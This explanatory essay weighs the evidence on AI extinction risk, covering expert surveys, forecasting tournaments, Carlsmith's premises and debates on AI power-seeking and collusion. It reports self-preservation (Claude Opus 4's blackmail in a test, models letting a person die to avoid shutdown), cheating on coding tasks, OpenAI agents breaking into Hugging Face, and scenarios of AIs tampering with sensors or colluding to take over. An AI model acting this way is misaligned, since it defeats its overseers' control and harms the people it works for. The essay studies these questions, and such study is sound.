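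Respondents in the latest survey also disagree with one another. A quarter put the probability at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no expert consensus to trust. The disagreement is a good reason not to cite "10 per cent" as if scientists had measured it. But if AI safety salaries were the only reason for the belief, most of these answers should have been close to zero.

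Money might still explain why people in the field give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related work who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their jobs may have biased them, or they may have taken those jobs because they were already worried. Some of the gap may come from loose definitions. Aorou (2022), in *Why Do AI Researchers Rate the Probability of Doom So Low?*, lowered an initial estimate of 80 per cent to between 20 and 40 after separating human extinction from outcomes that were merely unwelcome.

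### Who chose to answer the surveys?

When only one researcher in ten replies to a survey, the true median could be zero, because the other nine might all have answered zero. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised AI Impacts' links to effective altruism and objected that the wording of the extinction questions encouraged people to take the idea seriously.

An unrepresentative sample can greatly change a survey's result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a version of AI Impacts' question. Their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent, ten times the figure AI researchers had given in 2023. The wording and the date also differed, but people who attend an event about AI extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

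AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting such people. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The opening page of the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts has published, also mentions only progress. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few unworried researchers can have quit when they got to the questions on extinction.

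Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, but only about 10 per cent of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the most worried, removing them would lower the median to roughly the current 45th percentile, which by Grace's figures was still 5 per cent. She also found a median of 5 per cent among people who had given the subject little or very little thought. This second result is her best reply, because people who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire to promote it.

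Other differences in who replied were smaller or worked in the opposite direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are too optimistic about what AI can achieve.

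Grace is less persuasive about her funders. She says her team has little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work has been easy to find, but critics of the field complain about exactly that. The Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 survey and would have helped to pay for it if FTX hadn't gone bankrupt. The published questions and anonymised answers are more reassuring than Grace's account of her motives, because a hostile researcher could reanalyse them.

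Most of her evidence comes from the 2023 survey, in which 15 per cent of the people invited took part. That evidence makes it very unlikely that the 5 per cent figure arose because worried people were more likely to respond. The newer 10 per cent figure deserves a little more caution, because fewer people replied and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

### Two groups of forecasters

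In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, so both groups had a reason to argue hard.

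The tournament's AI experts gave a median estimate of near 3 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI this century, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely moved either group. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' figure as the estimate of the whole tournament.

This is the best evidence for the view that people with a stake in the subject exaggerate. The organisers chose the superforecasters for their forecasting records rather than their opinions on AI, and the superforecasters remained unconvinced after hearing the experts' arguments at length. Still, their estimate of 0.38 per cent is about a one in 260 chance that AI will kill everybody by 2100, and most people would be alarmed if an engineer gave the same odds of a bridge collapsing.

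How the organisers asked the question also affected the answers. Grace describes an experiment in the tournament report in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace thinks this doesn't undermine her own surveys, because someone who meant one in a million would probably write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She is probably right about that, but when the way a question is asked can change the answer so much, it is hard to know anyone's true estimate.

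Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, reached a very different answer at about the same time. According to the newsletter Future Matters, the team put the chance of an existential catastrophe through a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100. If somebody developed AGI by 2070, it put the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind at 38 per cent. The team attributed about four-fifths of its overall AI risk to takeover, which implies a takeover risk of roughly 30 per cent in that case. This is about twice the Future Fund's own estimate of 15 per cent for loss of control.

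Samotsvety's forecasters weren't all complete outsiders. Eli Lifland, who summarised the group's forecasts, was then writing about how effective altruists should compare existential risks with other causes. The two groups also weren't forecasting quite the same thing, because "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. But that difference can't explain all of the gap between their forecasts, which is far too wide. Evidently, people who are good at predicting elections and wars can still disagree widely about a danger with no precedent.

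Nobody can check these forecasts of catastrophe yet, but some of the shorter-term forecasts from 2022 can now be checked. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Machine-learning researchers have also moved the year by which they see a 50 per cent chance of machines outdoing people at every task, from 2059 to 2042. In 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI a 32 per cent chance of arriving by 2042, which now looks cautious by comparison, although the two definitions differ.

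The calmer forecasters therefore underestimated how fast AI would improve. This weakens their authority a little, because someone who expects slow progress has less reason to fear a machine takeover this century, though how fast AI improves is a separate question from how dangerous it is.

### After FTX's money vanished

FTX's collapse in November 2022 should have been a natural test of whether belief in AI extinction weakens when funding disappears. The test would require estimates of extinction risk from the same AI safety workers shortly before and after the collapse.

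The surveys of insiders are a poor substitute. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people in the field, and one reader was surprised at how high their answers were compared with earlier estimates. The 59 people who answered in February 2026 were a different group, and AI had advanced for years between the two surveys, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one donor's bankruptcy.

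AI Impacts asked researchers mostly the same questions before and after FTX went bankrupt. Its third survey, in October 2023, came fourteen months after the second, and the median probability of extinction was still 5 per cent. But most of those researchers had never depended on FTX. ChatGPT also appeared within three weeks of the bankruptcy, so even a clear change in opinion would have been hard to attribute to money. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety, and many people in the field never lost their income.

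Later events suggest that worry can rise or fall independently of funding. A Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, published on Insider.gr, says that those who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. New donors were starting to fund AI safety during that time. Public attention returned after OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test.

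Members of the public gain nothing from the alarm, and many now say they share it. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a mid-September 2026 poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and an average of 12 per cent thought it almost certain. These answers are weak evidence of danger, because the poll took place in the same week that warnings from AI researchers filled the news, but they do show that people can adopt the belief without being paid. Dima (2026) adds in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that the public considered the researchers' warnings genuine.

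### Warnings that cost something

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work did much to make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk freely about AI's dangers. He was 75 and already famous, so he risked less than a young researcher would have. But he didn't need a grant, and he was casting doubt on the value of his own life's work. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but he added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

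Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month prompted others to speak. Coxon said the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives who sounded calm in the press were frightened in private. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had left DeepMind after seven years, said he had also turned down offers from other AI companies. Given what these companies pay, turning them down is a more convincing sign of sincerity than signing a statement.

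Those who stay at the labs are harder to judge. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he considered absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because her lab pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so the videos can't be used to estimate how common such people are.

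In July 2026, more than 1,250 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says they included researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The letter warned that society might need more time to deal with the risks, and that the world had no way to deliberately slow AI development. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues carries little risk, particularly if your own bosses have signed too. The signatories were asking for a way to slow everyone down, which would leave their employers no further behind their rivals. Some of them spoke of social and safety risks without mentioning extinction, so the total isn't a count of people who expect it.

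In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a planned release on safety grounds. Delays like these cost a company money and give its competitors time to catch up. They are hard to explain if the alarm is marketing, since an advertiser wants customers to buy the product.

A more cynical explanation is that the companies could afford a delay because their revenues grew throughout this period. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers also has ordinary reasons to stop for a while, such as avoiding lawsuits and new laws. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI thought it couldn't safely run particular systems, but someone who had never worried about extinction might have made the same decision. Geoffrey Irving, a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind who puts the chance of extinction at about half, thinks the companies have done too little. He told Reuters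 that they exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

### Belief without pay

Sacrifices like Schwarz's make it hard to accuse everyone of greed, but people can also pick up a belief from their friends. Someone who has never received a grant may still have met most of their friends, or their spouse, through AI safety, and would find it painful to decide that the subject was a mistake. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the community a small world, giving the example of Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who are married to each other and are both among the community's most alarmed members. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of permanently losing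 control very soon. By November, he saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, though most of the community still expected such dangers to be years away.

If culture matters more than pay, belief should be strongest among people who spend their time with other believers, whoever employs them. There is some sign of this in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on interviews with 25 AI researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The staff hear the idea from colleagues every day, but they also have a financial interest in powerful AI and can see systems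 that the public can't. Twenty-five interviews are far too few to separate these influences.

Culture could therefore explain much of the gap between the AI safety leaders' 25 per cent and the machine-learning researchers' 10 per cent. It explains the researchers' own figure less convincingly, since those who had barely thought about the subject were about as worried as the rest. They may have absorbed a vague unease from films or the news, or they may have been unwilling to rule out a disaster when they had just been asked to imagine machines better than people at everything.

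People inside the community can have both better information and more anxious friends, and outsiders often cannot tell which explains their alarm. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because its own models were helping. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Cotra herself said that the debate urgently needed far more and better concrete evidence.

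## What was the technical case for extinction, and how well did it hold up?

By 2022 there were many versions of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Most shared three steps, none of which required the AI to be conscious or hate anyone. First, companies will build AI systems that pursue goals more capably than people can. Second, those goals may differ from what people want, because nobody knows a reliable way to give a machine a chosen goal. Third, money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong one has a reason to take control from people and stop them from correcting it.

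### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises that people could dispute one at a time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some kinds of work that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion; that make plans and carry them out; and that understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help those plans. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

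| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
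| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total comes from multiplying the six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is the chance of permanently losing control to AI. Extinction is one form that loss could take, so on these figures the probability of extinction is lower than 5 per cent.

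Changing the probability of one premise changes the total in proportion. Raising premise 3 from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the total to 10 per cent, and lowering it to 10 per cent reduces the total to 1.3 per cent. Raising premise 6 to 100 per cent would hardly change the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all the premises, he got totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood.

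In March 2022, Carlsmith told a Harvard audience that he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5 (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*). In May he added a note to the report putting his overall estimate above 10 per cent. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, but raising each of premises 2 to 5 by just a fifth, for example from 40 to 48 per cent, brings the overall estimate to 10.7 per cent.

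Multiplying many steps can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Someone who never calls anything more than 80 per cent likely will get at most 26 per cent from a six-step argument and 11 per cent from a ten-step one, even if both describe the same event. Carlsmith shared this concern and rewrote his argument with only three premises. The result was again about 5 per cent, but he had deliberately kept his figures consistent with his earlier estimate. He also noted that AI could cause a catastrophe in ways his premises didn't cover, so his total was a lower bound.

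Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, asked instead how humanity might survive. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or governments might ban it. If it were built, its goals might keep it from destroying people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that meant to. Humanity needs only one of these to work. If each had an even chance after the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, each would need a chance of more than 68 per cent. The calculation isn't comparable with Carlsmith's because it covers thousands of years, but it shows that a low estimate of the risk also depends on several uncertain judgements.

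### Would the systems pursue goals?

In August 2022, Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a long list of gaps in the argument. It begins with the word "goal-directed", which can describe very different machines. A thermostat has a goal in a weak sense. At the other extreme is a machine so intent on keeping a room at 68 degrees that it rebuilds the house, pays for research and founds a mining empire. Only a machine near that extreme has a strong reason to take over the world. A cleaning robot could keep a house tidy with a huge set of if-then reflexes, without ever looking for a cleverer method.

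Grace also expected customers to avoid extremely goal-directed AI, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Defenders of the argument replied that an AI acting on reflexes can solve only familiar problems. Humanity doesn't know how to prevent all disease, so a machine that did it would have to find a new method, and many new methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes the tasks harder, because once one party uses AI to win an election, the other needs an AI that can beat it.

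This reply is only partly convincing. AI systems found their own solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems without acquiring anything. A new method is more likely to be dangerous when the task involves other people and scarce resources, as winning an election does.

Events have gone against Grace on what companies would build. She described one possible future in which the economy mostly wanted programs like GPT-3 or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By 2026 the leading companies were building agents that plan and act over many steps. Carlsmith's doubts about premise 2 came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools would do the work instead, which now looks less likely. Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain and keeping his other figures gives an overall probability of about 10 per cent.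 But the existence of these agents doesn't show that they are near the mining-empire end of Grace's range.

### Would the goals be the wrong ones?

In 1998 two researchers described a program they were training to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum cited this case to show that people in the field knew about the problem before Yudkowsky wrote about it. It also shows that AI safety organisations didn't make up the problem to raise money.

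Carlsmith calls this a problem with proxies, meaning measures that stand in for what someone wants. Companies train AI systems partly by having people rate their answers, but a system may learn to get high ratings by deceiving the raters. He adds that even a perfect measure might not produce the right goal, because training selects for good performance, and a system can perform well for the wrong reasons. Evolution, for example, selected people who passed on their genes, but people came to want sex, food and status, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

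Grace accepted that training is imperfect, but asked how much the errors would matter. People's values differ too, and an AI whose values fell within the normal human range might be no worse than having a stranger in charge. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving one thing out of human values, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compared this to leaving the nose out of a face, which would ruin the face but is a mistake that programs trained on photographs almost never make. She guessed that such programs could learn values about as well.

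The size of an error matters less than where it occurs. Suppose people score every possible outcome from 0 to 100, and an AI's scores are never more than one point off. The outcome it scores highest can then be at most two points worse than the one people score highest. But if the AI scores every outcome perfectly except one, which people would score 0 and it scores 101, it will choose that one. Grace's critics feared this second kind of error. In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors that people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Training that rewards whatever looks good to people would reward this tampering as much as it rewards good outcomes.

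The critics also answered the comparison with faces. A program that draws realistic faces copies examples, but nobody has examples of superhuman work for a program to copy. When researchers instead make a program search for whatever a face detector scores highest, the result isn't a face. A reader of Grace's post pointed out that anyone can see whether a face is right, while people have to infer values from behaviour, which includes many mistakes. The critics made a good case that a serious error is possible, but they couldn't say how likely it is.

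In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the analogy between evolution and AI training. The three, who founded the job-automation company Mechanize, were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution can change only genes, which contain little of what a brain goes on to learn, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like upbringing, and that children raised where everyone thinks lending at interest is wrong will predictably think so too.

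A commenter replied that adjusting every connection isn't the same as controlling what each one does. Engineers choose a fairly simple rule for scoring the results, and the training procedure adjusts the connections to improve the score. Both points are fair. The difference from evolution makes the analogy much weaker, but better evidence would have to come from studying the models themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares offered some evidence in their book's online supplement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler, ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering after an update, and chatbots had encouraged some users' delusions. They thought this showed that AI systems have alien drives that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues answered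 that the behaviour was rare and humanlike, since people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They added that OpenAI's models had become far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Their argument about whether the drives are alien is the stronger one, but it matters less than they suggest. As another commenter pointed out, a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish motives would be dangerous too. These cases show that companies still release products with behaviour they didn't intend, which supports part of premise 3. But the models are becoming more obedient, which is evidence against the rest of it. If developers can remove most of the unwanted behaviour before or soon after release, building a safe system may not be much harder than building an attractive one.

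### Would they seek power?

Carlsmith thought a misaligned AI would be a different kind of problem from a plane crash or radioactive contamination, because it could deliberately work against the people trying to fix it. Stuart Russell's well-known explanation is that a machine told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

Alex Turner, a researcher who later left Google DeepMind, produced formal results in support of the idea that a machine would avoid being switched off under most of the goals it might have. Suppose, for example, that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the machine choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be the one that best meets its goal, staying on is the better choice three times out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, it is the better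 choice 99 times out of 100.

This reasoning is sound and anyone can check it, but the calculation treats every goal as equally likely, and developers don't choose goals at random. They can train a system to accept being switched off. Carlsmith said in his talk that this would be a lot of progress but is hard to get right, because a machine too willing to be switched off may switch itself off.

Grace objected that power is also hard to get. She would like some good romance, and ruling the universe might help, but it is so difficult that she never considers it. The same is true of most goals for most people. For an AI to try taking over, it would have to find this so easy that it went from a ridiculous plan to the obvious one. Her critics replied that it would become easier as the systems improved. That may be so, but it means that misaligned systems could behave well for years simply because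 a takeover wouldn't be worth the effort.

The most direct evidence came from Anthropic's blackmail test and a related invented scenario, in which several models chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. These results support the claim that a capable model can recognise shutdown as an obstacle and act to avoid it. They don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers built the situations to make harmful choices available. The models might also have been imitating characters from fiction.

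The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went further, because their target was real. While carrying out a task, they gained access that nobody had given them, which is a form of power, so it is hard to dismiss all such behaviour as role play. But breaking into one company to get through a test is far from wanting lasting control over people, and even further from causing the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4, which Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

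### Could they take control?

Grace thinks people overestimate what a single clever mind can do. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably sell its work like everyone else, with the money going to its owners.

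She adds that even large differences in intelligence often don't bring power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI systems would also start without property, votes or anyone's trust.

Her critics didn't dispute most of this, but said it described only the first machines to overtake people. They said companies would keep building better machines and running more of them, until together the machines could do more than humanity. Carlsmith similarly argued that humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees, though no single human conquered them. The comparison works only if the machines end up on the same side, and they might instead check one another's power. People would also have AI tools, and would get better at controlling the systems with experience.

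Grace's most awkward objection was that the argument would also prove that corporations will destroy the world, since they pursue goals that differ from society's and can do things that no individual can. The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who disagree, leak information, resign and need to eat, so no company can grow far beyond what people can do. This is a good answer, but Grace had anticipated it. If those limits make corporations safe, anyone making the argument about AI has to show that AI won't have similar limits.

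The case for extinction depends heavily on how fast AI systems improve. Progress could speed up if AI helps to build better AI, but Grace pointed out that technology has always helped to improve technology without progress exploding. METR found that Anthropic's models had helped the company roughly double its pace. This is some evidence of a feedback loop, but a doubling is compatible with both a steady speed-up and an explosion.

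Carlsmith gave premise 5 a probability of only 40 per cent because he expected people to notice the early failures and react. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided human cloning. But he thought governments' response to COVID-19 showed that a warning may not be enough. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were the sort of correction he hoped for, but they were voluntary, involved only one company and addressed failures it had detected. Correction would be harder if a system could hide its failures or a developer would lose too much by stopping.

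### Could anything prove the argument wrong?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to test. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They say Yudkowsky and Soares instead explain whatever happens after the fact, treating a chatbot's bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives and its good behaviour as the result of training to seem friendly, which reveals little about its real goals. By that reasoning, Barnett and colleagues reply, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

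The cookie example is a little unfair, because the office didn't train the colleague to seem generous. Good behaviour is weak evidence if a badly misaligned system would behave just as well. But such a system would have to be good at hiding its goals, and early models weren't good at hiding anything. People rarely caught them plotting, which is real evidence against the idea that training usually produces murderous goals. That evidence will weaken as models get better at telling when someone is testing them.

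One commenter replied that many arguments about AI have to rely on logic, because there are good reasons to expect the worst behaviour only from very capable systems. When researchers produce a small version of that behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The commenter is right that an argument can be sound before the event it predicts happens, and that "nothing has happened yet" is a poor answer to a claim about machines nobody has built. But the argument still depends on its premises, and some of them are about how training works, which people can investigate now.

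Others have said the optimists' view is just as hard to test. Someone who expects powerful agents to kill everyone and someone who expects the same agents to make everyone rich may agree on everything that happens before then. That is a fair defence of taking the danger seriously, but not of being nearly certain about it. Yudkowsky says an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as people can be sure an ice cube will melt in hot tea without knowing what shape it will take as it melts. But people are sure about the ice because they have often seen it melt, and nobody has comparable experience with powerful AI.

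Barnett and colleagues also deny that humanity will get only one try. They argue that AI systems will pass through a long middle period in which they can resist control in some situations but not others. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect people to see what goes wrong and fix it, as they did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that baby dragons may be easy to manage, but their owners will still have to face the adults. They don't address what people could learn from practice, but the difficulty they raise is real, because a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to win will look safe in every test until it is strong enough.

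The charge of unfalsifiability fits Carlsmith much less well. He chose 2070 partly because many of his readers would live to see whether he was right, and he said what would have to happen first. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) turned his premises into narrower claims, for example that some systems will be able to detect whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can test on each new model.

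### Which premises can readers check?

Readers can now check much of the first half of Carlsmith's argument by looking at what companies build. They can also follow the reasoning that power is useful for most goals, and see from decades of examples that training often produces behaviour nobody intended. They can do all of this without trusting the people who make the argument.

Premises 3 and 5 still rest mainly on judgement. Premise 3 depends on guesses about how hard it will be to make future systems safe and whether tests will catch the unsafe ones. Premise 5 depends on a guess about how well governments and companies will respond to machines that don't yet exist. Premise 4 depends partly on the same guesses. Premise 6 is mostly a question of values, since a few people would be content for AI systems to inherit the world if those systems had good lives.

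The total depends heavily on the guesses for premises 3 and 5. With Carlsmith's original figures for the other four premises, the total is 0.3 per cent if someone gives these two a probability of 10 per cent each, and 26 per cent if they give them 90 per cent each. No experiment so far can show which estimate is closer to the truth, so people's friends, employers and temperament have plenty of room to influence their answers.

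Carlsmith wrote that he talked about AI mostly with friends and colleagues, that nearly all of them were in that circle because they were worried about it, and that he expected this to affect his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct. He thanked Yudkowsky, Soares, Cotra and Grace, among others, for comments on drafts. Beckstead, who later led the Future Fund, had guided the project. The founders of Mechanize have a different reason to be careful with their own guesses, because a halt to AI development would put them out of business.

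## Would many AI systems act together against people?

In some accounts of extinction, a single AI system becomes capable enough to defeat humanity alone. Others start with systems about as clever as a person. One such system could not overpower the world, so a great many would have to collude, meaning cooperate with one another against the wishes of the people who run them.

To critics, the idea that many AI systems would act together against people sounds like a conspiracy theory. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a non-specialist's reading of the best-known account of this kind, sums it up as copies of an AI that "coordinate and conspire" while people fail to oversee them. Most people distrust stories about huge plots, because plotters quarrel and somebody usually reveals the plan. If AI systems do the same, the danger is smaller, and the ones that stay on people's side could help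 stop the others.

### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that even AI systems of human-level ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everybody. Other writers had already argued that a superintelligence could do this.

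His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do on a computer. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

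A reader who doubted this figure checked it by another method and largely accepted it. A company that spends as much on running a language model as it spent on training it gets roughly as much text as the model was trained on. For GPT-3, that was a significant fraction of all the text on the internet. But the reader expected the number of copies to level off in a few years, while their quality kept improving.

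Karnofsky considered whether AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He thought they wouldn't if their goals differed from people's and they were willing to coordinate, because then only the total numbers and resources on each side would matter. He expected some warning signs but compared the AIs to a population before a civil war. People avoid a doomed rebellion, then start fighting quite suddenly once they see that enough others will join.

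Both answers assume that the AIs would coordinate. Cold Takes states this assumption openly, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that cooperate to overthrow humanity. The post makes a good case that a united population of AIs would be extremely dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect one. When readers raised this, Karnofsky said he would feel extremely nervous if humanity's main protection from AIs that each wanted to defeat it was that they had different goals and couldn't agree. Most people would too, but this assumes that each AI already wants to defeat humanity, which is again the question of whether a single system would be misaligned.

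### Could AIs trust one another in secret?

One commenter said Karnofsky's assumption requires AIs to want to coordinate, be willing to and be able to. Plotters need to trust each other, since anyone who approaches the wrong partner gets caught. People who expect AIs to be good at this usually say the AIs could inspect one another's code or merge their goals. The commenter replied that whatever lets one AI verify another's intentions should also help the people who oversee them. If AIs plotted by email, for example, their overseers might read the emails, or somebody could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. A company can also examine its own AI far more closely than a rival company's AI can.

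Karnofsky answered that this seemed to assume powerful techniques for making AI do what its owners intend, which nobody should take for granted. The commenter replied that the argument didn't depend on how easy such techniques were. The commenter was claiming only that the two difficulties go together, so a story in which AIs trust one another completely while people can't read them at all is probably unrealistic.

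This is a strong objection to stories in which AIs from rival companies unite. It applies less easily to copies of one model, because they may understand each other without having to prove anything. It also depends on people using their access before the plot succeeds.

### Drexler, Yudkowsky and Cannell

In a 2022 post on LessWrong, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, complained that many researchers dismissed any safety plan involving several AI systems because they assumed the systems would inevitably collude. The researcher Paul Christiano had examined that assumption in 2015, but Drexler said he had still not seen anyone argue for it explicitly.

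Drexler argued that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly. It is harder among many systems with different histories and aims, especially if one defector can make the plan fail. Because developers choose most of these conditions, he concluded only that at least some groups of very capable AIs would not collude. To refute him, an opponent would have to show that every possible group would collude.

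Yudkowsky replied with what he called the standard argument. If people tried to make twenty much smarter entities betray one another, when all twenty would do better by cooperating, the entities would find a way to cooperate. He argued that they could predict one another's thinking well enough to cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the arrangement, because they can't predict the AIs that well.

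Drexler said this wasn't an argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach required something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector. He could also believe that fairly weak systems, built by current methods, might fail to cooperate. But he asked what anyone could do with weak systems that would stop somebody else's stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people could use the weak systems to plan and build defences first, so that stronger systems could plot with limited effect.

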